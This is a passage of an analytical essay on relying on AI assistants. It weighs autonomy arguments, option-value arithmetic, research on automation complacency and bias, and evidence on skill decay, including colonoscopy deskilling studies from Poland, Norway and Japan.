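Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, makes a more radical case for letting people bind themselves. He distinguishes *de facto* freedom, or how many worthwhile options a person has, from *de jure* autonomy, her right to decide matters that mainly concern herself. Freedom is one good among others, and she may trade some of it for something she values more. Forcing her to keep her options open would violate her autonomy even if it left her with more freedom. Feinberg counts choosing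 which skills to cultivate among life's basic decisions, so on his view people may let a skill lapse permanently, even if that is foolish.

He does not exempt slavery. He thinks a competent adult could in principle choose it, perhaps in return for a fortune paid to a charity. The state may still refuse to enforce the contract, for example because enforcement would mean hunting down runaways and prosecuting anyone who helped them. These reasons do not depend on protecting the slave from his own decision.

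Feinberg's argument is persuasive about coercion, but it doesn't address what happens to the person afterwards. Wall distinguishes an autonomous life from a life that someone autonomously chose. A woman might freely enter a marriage in which her husband makes all the decisions. Feinberg would defend her right to enter it, and Wall would take into account the autonomy she loses afterwards. The two views are compatible, so an analyst may have every right to become unable to work without an AI assistant and still have less control over her working life once she does.

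### Consent to a gradual loss

Feinberg defends irrevocable choices only if they are voluntary and informed. His hardest case, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit large estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Later he loses his ideals and begs her to release him. Feinberg thinks the promise still binds her, because the young man foresaw this change and gave up his right to revoke for that reason. Feinberg adds that she might still break the promise out of pity, but she should admit that she is breaking it.

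The analyst never made a decision like that. She accepted a draft on Monday and another on Tuesday, and no single draft noticeably weakened her skills. Agreeing to each draft is not the same as agreeing to their combined effect. Yet people can consent to gradual harms. A smoker who knows the risks accepts them, even though no single cigarette is likely to kill him. Richard Arneson, a philosopher quoted by Feinberg, holds that a person who chooses voluntarily takes responsibility for "all the foreseeable consequences" to himself.

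The analyst could have foreseen her loss in general terms, since everyone knows that people get rusty. But on her first day nobody could have told her how quickly her drafting would decline or how easily it would come back, and researchers still disagree about such questions. She can bear some responsibility for the result without having agreed to it, and her responsibility would not cancel anyone else's. Mill thought that a person who encourages another to rely on him, and to build plans on that reliance, takes on new obligations that "cannot be ignored". That supports the view of Manzini and colleagues that developers owe something to the people who come to depend on them.

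Unlike a contract, a gradual loss leaves many chances to stop. The analyst could write one report a month by herself and see how it goes. If she then decided to continue with the assistant, her consent would be much better informed than any agreement she clicked through at the start. But each time she decides, stopping has become harder. Once she can no longer realistically stop, her continued use is as weak a sign of consent as the slave's failure to leave. A person can consent to a gradual loss, then, if she renews her consent while she can still go back and has some idea of what she is losing.

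This also limits one of Dworkin's remedies. For decisions such as suicide, he suggests an enforced waiting period, so that people do not act irreversibly in a temporary state of fear or depression. A waiting period works by postponing a decision, but people can lose a skill gradually without ever deciding to. Regular checks would suit that kind of loss better.

### What it is worth to keep the choice open

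Reversibility can also have practical value because people learn things after they choose. Dworkin quotes Mill as saying that individuals are less likely to be the best judges of their own interests when they decide irrevocably about a distant future. They judge before they have any experience of the result, and they cannot reverse that judgment "even after experience has condemned it".

Economists have formalised a similar idea. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could afterwards restore. If the owners wait, they may learn how much people value the wilderness while they can still choose whether to build. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) analyses the same kind of problem. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an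 irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more, but does not require people to dislike risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to the analyst. If she hands over her drafting now, she gains 3 points compared with doing it herself. Later she will learn whether the assistant is good for her work, which would gain her 10 more points, or bad for it, which would lose her 10. She puts the chances at 0.6 and 0.4. If she waits, she gives up the 3 points but can decide once she knows.

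| Choice | Now | Later, if good (0.6) | Later, if bad (0.4) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate with no way back | 3 | 10 | −10 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Delegate and go back freely | 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Delegate and go back at cost *r* | 3 | 10 | −*r* | 9 − 0.4*r* |

If delegation is irreversible, it is worth 5 on average, with 3 from the immediate gain and 6 − 4 = 2 from the later stage. Waiting is worth 6, so she should wait, even though delegating would probably turn out well. If she can go back freely, delegating is worth 9. Reversibility therefore adds 4 points to delegation, which is the value of avoiding a 40 percent chance of losing 10. She ends up 3 points better off, because without reversibility she would wait and get 6. Since reversibility makes starting to use the assistant more attractive, one can argue for it without opposing the use of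 AI.

"Option value" can mean two things here. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning for someone who has kept the choice open. Waiting is worth 6 to the analyst if she will learn about the assistant, but only 2 if she must decide later without knowing more, so this value is 4. The version used in research on business investment measures the net value of waiting, which is 6 minus 5, or 1. Information can therefore be very valuable and still give her only a slight reason to wait.

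Going back usually involves some loss. Let *r* be the time, effort and mistakes it would take to recover the skill. She bears this loss only if the assistant proves bad, so delegating is worth 9 − 0.4*r*. That is better than waiting if *r* is below 7.5. Between 7.5 and 10, she would go back if the assistant proved bad, but she would have done better to wait. Above 10, she would do better to stay with a bad assistant than to relearn the work, so formal exit would have no value to her even if she had it, and delegating is again worth only 5.

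### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model treats the relearning cost, *r*, as fixed, but skills fade over time. Suppose *r* starts at zero and rises by one point a month. If the analyst would need five months to discover that the assistant is bad, delegating has an expected value of 7. If she would need nine months, the expected value is 5.4, which is less than that of waiting. The result depends on whether she learns about the assistant faster than she loses the skill. Experiments on relearning could provide realistic values for *r*. Practice also has value in the model, because while *r* is below 10, each point that practice takes off it is worth 0.4 points to her today.

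The model also assumes that she will find out whether the assistant is good. Buijsman and colleagues argue that long reliance can weaken the judgement she would need to tell. If she would recognise a bad assistant only half the time, freely reversible delegation is worth 7 instead of 9, and reversibility adds 2 points instead of 4. On the other hand, in the model she learns as much by waiting as by using the assistant, which is unrealistic if she can find out only from experience with her own files. If waiting taught her nothing, it would be worth 2, less than even irreversible delegation.

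These difficulties are partly specific to skills, but economists have also questioned how general the result is. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) said it was unresolved whether irreversibility still favours delay once some of the usual assumptions are relaxed.

Effects on other people are also missing. A bad draft may harm a claimant more than it harms the analyst, and then Mill's and Feinberg's defences of her choice no longer apply, because they require that it mainly concern herself. If all her colleagues delegate too, the company may have nobody left who can check the assistant or train a newcomer, even though each person's choice was sensible on its own. Dworkin draws on a similar argument of Mill's about working hours. Workers may all prefer a shorter day, but none of them can realistically take one unless the others do. Likewise,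 analysts who all want to keep up their drafting might need a common rule that sets aside time for it. Such a rule would not be paternalistic, because it would help them do what they already want.

Finally, using the assistant may change the analyst's preferences, which the points treat as fixed. Before she started, she might have scored never writing her own reports again as a loss of 10. After two years she might score it as a gain of 2, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which score to use. Feinberg lets the earlier judgement prevail when a person has deliberately bound herself to it, as the young Russian did. The analyst did not bind herself, so on his account her present view should probably count. Buijsman and colleagues would first ask whether she could have become aware that her values were changing.

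## How people stop checking automated advice

The analyst can resume drafting herself in time only if she notices that the assistant is drafting badly. To notice, she has to check its drafts against the file, and people tend to check less the longer a machine has worked well. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before anyone drafted with a language model.

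### The ironies of automation

Engineers usually automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In a chemical plant or power station, this often means watching the controls and taking over when something goes wrong.

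Taking over from the automatic system is harder than running the plant on an ordinary day. Something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill than average, but his skills have faded because he has spent his shifts watching instead of practising. If he mistimes a correction, he may set the process swinging and then be unable to tell whether the fault or his correction caused the swings. He also doesn't know the current state of the plant well. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In an emergency there is no time for that. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

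Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to oversee a computer that was brought in because human judgement was not good enough, since it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it.

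The analyst has some advantages over an operator monitoring a dial. Her file does not change while she reads it, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not short of time. But the analyst's manager expects four reports a week, which limits her time, and after a long run of good drafts she has as little to notice as the operator does when the dial is steady.

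Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators could still run it without the automation, and evidently wanted to.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation bias* means following automated advice, or missing problems it doesn't flag, despite other available evidence to the contrary. The term now appears in European Union law. It differs from automation complacency, which concerns how closely people watch a system rather than the decisions they reach.

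Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An insurance analyst makes an omission error if she misses that a claimant has submitted the same invoice twice because the assistant did not mention it. She makes a commission error if she rejects a claim because the assistant said the policy had lapsed, although the file shows it was in force.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. They compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This suggests that competing work, more than the tedium Bainbridge emphasised, drew their attention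 away.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

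On the six events where the aid stayed silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. They still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed.

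The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94 percent of events, but their average estimate afterwards was 81 percent. They thought it missed nearly one event in five and still did not watch the gauges closely enough. Telling them how reliable it was might have made them check even less.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine is handling. She may not look at the other evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. Their review found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

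### When checking pays

Skipping a check is not always a mistake, because checking takes time that the analyst could spend on something else. Whether it is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *r*, the assistant's reliability, or the probability that a draft is right;
- *L*, the loss if a wrong draft goes out;
- *d*, the chance that she catches an error when she checks;
- *c*, the cost of checking.

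If she sends a draft unchecked, her expected loss is (1 − *r*) × *L*. If she checks it, she always pays *c*, and she still loses *L* when the draft is wrong and she misses the error, which has a probability of (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*). Checking therefore reduces her expected loss by (1 − *r*) × *L* × *d*, and it pays when

(1 − *r*) × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong report takes her 200 minutes to correct and a check takes one minute. In the last column of the table, she checks only when doing so saves time on average.

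| Reliability (*r*) | Chance of catching an error (*d*) | Minutes saved by a check | Does checking pay? | Wrong reports sent per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Yes | 2 |
| 0.995 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.8 | No | 10 |

When the assistant's reliability rises from 0.99 to 0.995, checking no longer saves the user time, so she reasonably stops. The time she can expect to lose per report, including any checking, falls from 1.4 minutes to 1. But more than twice as many wrong reports now go out, even though the assistant has improved.

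In the last row, the assistant is no better than before, but the analyst has lost so much skill that she catches only half as many errors as she used to. Checking is again no longer worth her time, and her expected loss rises from 1.4 minutes to 2. In both cases, her manager would see an analyst who no longer checks. Her choice is sensible each time, given her current skill, but in the second case she is worse off than when she started.

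To use the formula, she has to know how reliable the assistant is and how good she is at catching its mistakes. In practice, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, people act on their beliefs about the system's accuracy, their own accuracy, and what is at stake. They can be wrong about any of these.

Average reliability can also mislead her. Suppose nine files in ten are routine and the assistant gets 99.9 percent of those right, but only 95.9 percent of the unusual ones. Its overall reliability is 99.5 percent, so checking every draft takes more time than it saves. Checking only the unusual ones is worthwhile, because each check takes one minute and saves about 6.6 on average. But she has to recognise an unusual file before studying it closely, which takes much of the judgement she may be losing.

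Users also become more likely to defer to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An analyst can check a date against the file in seconds, but may have to redo most of the work to check whether a report weighs the evidence fairly.

### Faulty advice from language models

Researchers have tested doctors by planting errors in the advice they receive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations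 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

In a trial of doctors who had all received 20 hours of training, those given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. The training therefore did not fully protect doctors from faulty advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show that faulty advice is worse than none. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, observes that the trial also cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral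 Nudges*, found that showing accuracy cues beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points, so better design may help.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so these figures are a poor guide to how many errors occur in real clinics. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Part of the problem may therefore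 be how people take advice from any source.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, a term they reserve for cases where the person still thinks about the problem. Their experiments used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

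In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles of this type alone, and 238 others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it only slightly more than half the time. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone.

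When people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed its wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates how often they accepted the answer without checking it. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to choose anyway, so some would have made the same mistake without it. Others may have thought about its explanation and found it convincing. The drop in puzzle accuracy, from 45.8 percent for people working alone to 31.5 percent with the faulty chatbot, is better evidence of the harm.

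In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the faulty answers they saw, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. But they still got only 45.5 percent right when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2 percent when they had to solve a puzzle without it. Under the checking formula, someone who realises that an adviser is wrong about half the time should check nearly everything it says. But with only seven puzzles, participants had little time to learn how often the chatbot was wrong.

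Time pressure, which the analyst also faces, lowered accuracy in another experiment. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 percent right when it was accurate and 12.1 percent when it was faulty. Under the same limit, participants got 32.6 percent right on a puzzle without the chatbot. A good assistant can therefore help people most when they don't have time to check its answers.

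Shaw and Nave regard AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Their results do not depend on that theory, and the students in Skitka's flight simulator had earlier also followed a faulty aid against better evidence. Shaw and Nave's experiments covered a single session and one type of puzzle, so they cannot show whether people become more or less careful as they get to know an assistant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. That could reduce checking further, since people often look something up because they realise they don't know it.

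There is less direct evidence about ordinary office work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey measured perceived effort and did not test whether workers missed more mistakes. Some may have had good reason to think less about a routine task. By contrast, most of the frequent users in Kemp's survey reported no change in mental effort.

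### Deferring to a more accurate system

If an assistant is right more often than its user, she may do best to follow it, and checking could make things worse if she overrules good advice. Some medical evidence supports this. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent on complex cases and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent, so many of the doctors would probably have done better by copying its answers. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It also reduced reading work by 44 percent, with no increase in cancers that came to light between screenings.

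This argument is sound when the user knows that the system is more accurate than anything else she could consult. The students in the flight simulator had been warned about the aid and knew that the gauges were perfect, yet they followed the aid even though looking at a gauge took only a moment. The argument does not excuse those commission errors, nor would it excuse the analyst for repeating a false statement about a policy when the policy is in the file in front of her.

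It also fits omission errors poorly, because an assistant that overlooks a problem gives no advice about it to follow. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the prompts to 39 percent with them. A screening programme might still find more cancers overall, as the Swedish one did, but the patients who benefit are not the ones whose cancers a reader working alone would have found.

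Errors can also harm people who had no part in the decision to stop checking. The analyst saves time when she stops checking an assistant that is 99.5 percent reliable, but five claimants in a thousand now get a wrong report, up from two. If a wrong report causes a loss of 1,000 minutes, including the claimant's trouble, a check saves 4 minutes on average and is worth making again. Whether she makes it depends on her employer giving her the time.

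Finally, users often do not know how accurate a system is. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the program's overall accuracy. Users can know that a system is reliable only if someone keeps checking it, but each user can save time by leaving that work to others.

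The formula leaves out this shared benefit and what the analyst gains from practice. At a reliability of 0.995, a check takes her only 0.2 minutes more than it saves. If checking also helps her stay able to recognise a bad draft, it may well be worth the extra time, because she will need that ability to judge whether she should stop using the assistant.

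## How practised skills fade and whether they return

An analyst who gives up her assistant has to draft with the skill she has left while she rebuilds the rest. The relearning cost, *r* in the earlier arithmetic, depends on how far her drafting has slipped and how quickly it comes back. Psychologists have studied both questions since the nineteenth century, mostly in people who stopped practising. The most direct evidence on what happens when AI takes over part of a practised skill comes from studies of doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and the results are mixed.

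### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on people who learned a task, went without practice and then took a test. Less than a day after training, their performance had fallen by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. After more than a year, it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then scored below about 92 percent of the group's scores at the end of training.

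People kept physical skills longer than mental ones, and did better on tasks judged on speed than on tasks judged on accuracy. They also forgot natural tasks more slowly than artificial ones. Drafting a claims report is a natural task, which helps the analyst, but it is mental work and her manager judges it on accuracy. She will probably keep her ability to type longer than her ability to choose which facts belong in the first paragraph.

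The averages may overstate how much skill the analyst has lost. People in such experiments often train for only hours or days and then stop completely, whereas she wrote reports for years before she had an assistant. Continuing to practise a task well after learning it, which psychologists call overlearning, slows forgetting. She also still practises parts of the job by reading files and correcting drafts. But she no longer practises putting a file in order from scratch, and that is where she got stuck when she tried to work alone.

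### Why relearning is usually quicker

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments on his own memory. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then timed how long he needed to learn the same lists again. He called the share of the original effort that he no longer needed the *savings*:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

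When Ebbinghaus relearned lists of nonsense syllables, he saved about 58 percent of the original work after 20 minutes, 34 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month. He lost most of the benefit within the first day and much less over the following weeks.

A test of what someone can remember would miss some of this. In 1978 the psychologist Thomas Nelson found savings in relearning even for items that people could neither recall nor recognise. One explanation, from Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, is that how firmly a memory is stored differs from how easily a person can reach it at a given moment. In their account, disuse mainly makes a memory harder to reach, and a little practice restores access. The analyst gave up after one slow report, which may have told her very little about how she would have managed by the tenth report.

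The effort of relearning a skill is the effort of first learning it multiplied by (1 − savings). To take an invented example, if drafting took her six months to learn and savings were 75 percent, she would need about six weeks to relearn it. In the earlier model, the relearning effort *r* rose by one point a month without limit, but Ebbinghaus's curve suggests that it would climb quickly and then level off. Delegating beats waiting in that model as long as *r* stays below 7.5, so if *r* levelled off at 5, trying the assistant would be worthwhile however long she took to discover that it was bad.

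It would be rash to rely on relearning being faster. Ebbinghaus relearned lists of syllables, which are a poor stand-in for professional judgement, and he could always check his answers. The analyst needs time to work slowly and someone who can tell her what is wrong with her drafts. If the policies and the law have changed in the meantime, she also has to learn the changes from scratch.

### Four Polish clinics

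In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through a patient's large bowel and removes suspicious growths. Doctors especially want to find adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Their *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. A higher rate is associated with better protection against bowel cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. A clinic can measure a doctor's unaided performance unusually directly by switching the software off and counting what the doctor finds.

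*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before it arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the change to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

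Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. On AI-free days afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), though these were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest change.

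Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed places to patients on the waiting list. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those done with AI, in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier schedule could have tired the doctors or left them less time. But if the new patients mostly filled places that screening had used, the doctors' total workload may not have risen much.

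A change in the mix of patients seems the more serious worry. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out.

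The results from the days when the doctors used AI add to the doubt. With the software on, they found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though chance could explain the difference. The result is consistent with either a drop in skill that the software partly made up for or fewer adenomas among the patients of early 2022.

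The fall was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the fourteen men, though the men's drop was small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. The researchers say this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high figure is often partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average.

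Even if the fall was real, it may not have been a loss of skill. Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The doctors also kept doing colonoscopies without AI throughout, so they were still practising. Budzyń's team cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less while the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less thoroughly when the software is off. That is closer to the complacency seen in control rooms than to forgetting, and it would probably be easier to reverse.

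In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues interpret the Polish results more favourably. They suggest *skill reallocation*, in which doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and focus on other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This is possible, but there is no sign in the Polish data that the doctors got better at anything else. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. Sánchez classes the evidence as a "signal", a label for findings that rest on one study or on a design open to confounding.

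### Taking the software away

The Polish doctors never stopped using AI, so their results cannot show what happens when doctors stop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 procedures in each of these three phases. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

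Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent after losing access to it. Their odds of finding one (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of not finding it) were 0.93 times as high in the last phase as in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no change, the study did not detect any deskilling.

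The other seven doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent after its removal. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, there was almost no lasting change (odds ratio 1.03). Three doctors with below-average rates did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the final phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

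This is good evidence against a large, lasting loss. It is weaker evidence about people who have come to rely on a tool, because the software made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors even while it was on. If they mostly ignored it, removing it would have changed little for them. The less experienced doctors found more with its help and did no worse after it was removed than before they had it. But they were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss.

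Averages can also hide changes in individual doctors. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1 to 28.5 percent, and another's rose from 14.3 to 27.7 percent, though the second doctor's final figure comes from only 47 procedures. Pedersen and colleagues count three experienced doctors who got worse and three who got better, much as one would expect from chance. They also averaged over the whole phase after the software was removed, so a brief dip at the start would be hard to see. If doctors did get worse while relearning to work without AI, the dip was too short or too small to show up in the total.

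### Three years of mixed use

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half the examination rooms had AI detection software, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched patients on their recorded characteristics and analysed 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and the same number without. The study included 53 doctors, according to the researchers' *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

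The researchers tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls after each procedure depending on whether the result is better or worse than a target. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 percent before the software arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it. Doctors who had started below 25 percent showed no significant improvement or decline there. The researchers think the stronger doctors may have learned something from the software and applied it to unaided work.

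They may also have improved because they had three more years of practice, a problem that Pedersen and colleagues raise about both this study and their own. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, cautions that the research team included developers of the software and that the study left out beginners.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the same data, doctors found more of the serious growths in the rooms without AI, including 31 invasive cancers against 16 in the rooms with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, large enough that a doctor would hardly need AI to see them. They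 think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

That answer is plausible, but if the matching missed something important about cancer, it may have missed something about adenomas too, which would make every comparison between the two kinds of room less reliable. The finding that matters most here is less affected by this problem, because it follows unaided detection over time and does not depend on comparing the rooms.

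### Whether the results conflict

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 53 |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after | 2,356 |
| Exposure to AI | About three months | 100 to 312 procedures each | Up to three years |
| When doctors worked unaided | On AI-free days, with AI still in use on others | After AI had gone | In AI-free rooms, with AI still in use in others |
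| What counted | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more | An adenoma of any size |
| Result | Odds ratio 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | Odds ratio 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | No decline |

Chance alone could explain why the Polish study found deskilling and the Norwegian study did not. Their confidence intervals overlap, and dividing the Polish odds ratio by the Norwegian one gives about 0.75, with an interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.03, which includes 1, the value for no difference. In percentage points, the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a change between a fall of about 5 and a rise of about 3, while the smallest fall in the Polish interval is 1.6 points. A true loss of between 2 and 5 points would fit both studies.

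This comparison is rough because the studies counted different things. A doctor who searches less thoroughly might overlook tiny adenomas but still notice a growth of 5 millimetres. The Polish rate would then fall and the Norwegian rate would not, even if the doctors had changed in the same way. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. If it is right, the doctors did get worse, but mostly at finding the growths least likely to cause harm soon.

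The timing differed as well. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may occur while doctors alternate between assisted and unaided work, and disappear once the software is gone. This would be encouraging for anyone who wants to stop using it. But the Japanese results fit this explanation less well, since those doctors also alternated, for much longer, and their performance did not decline. They may have adapted over time, or the change in patients may have caused the Polish decline.

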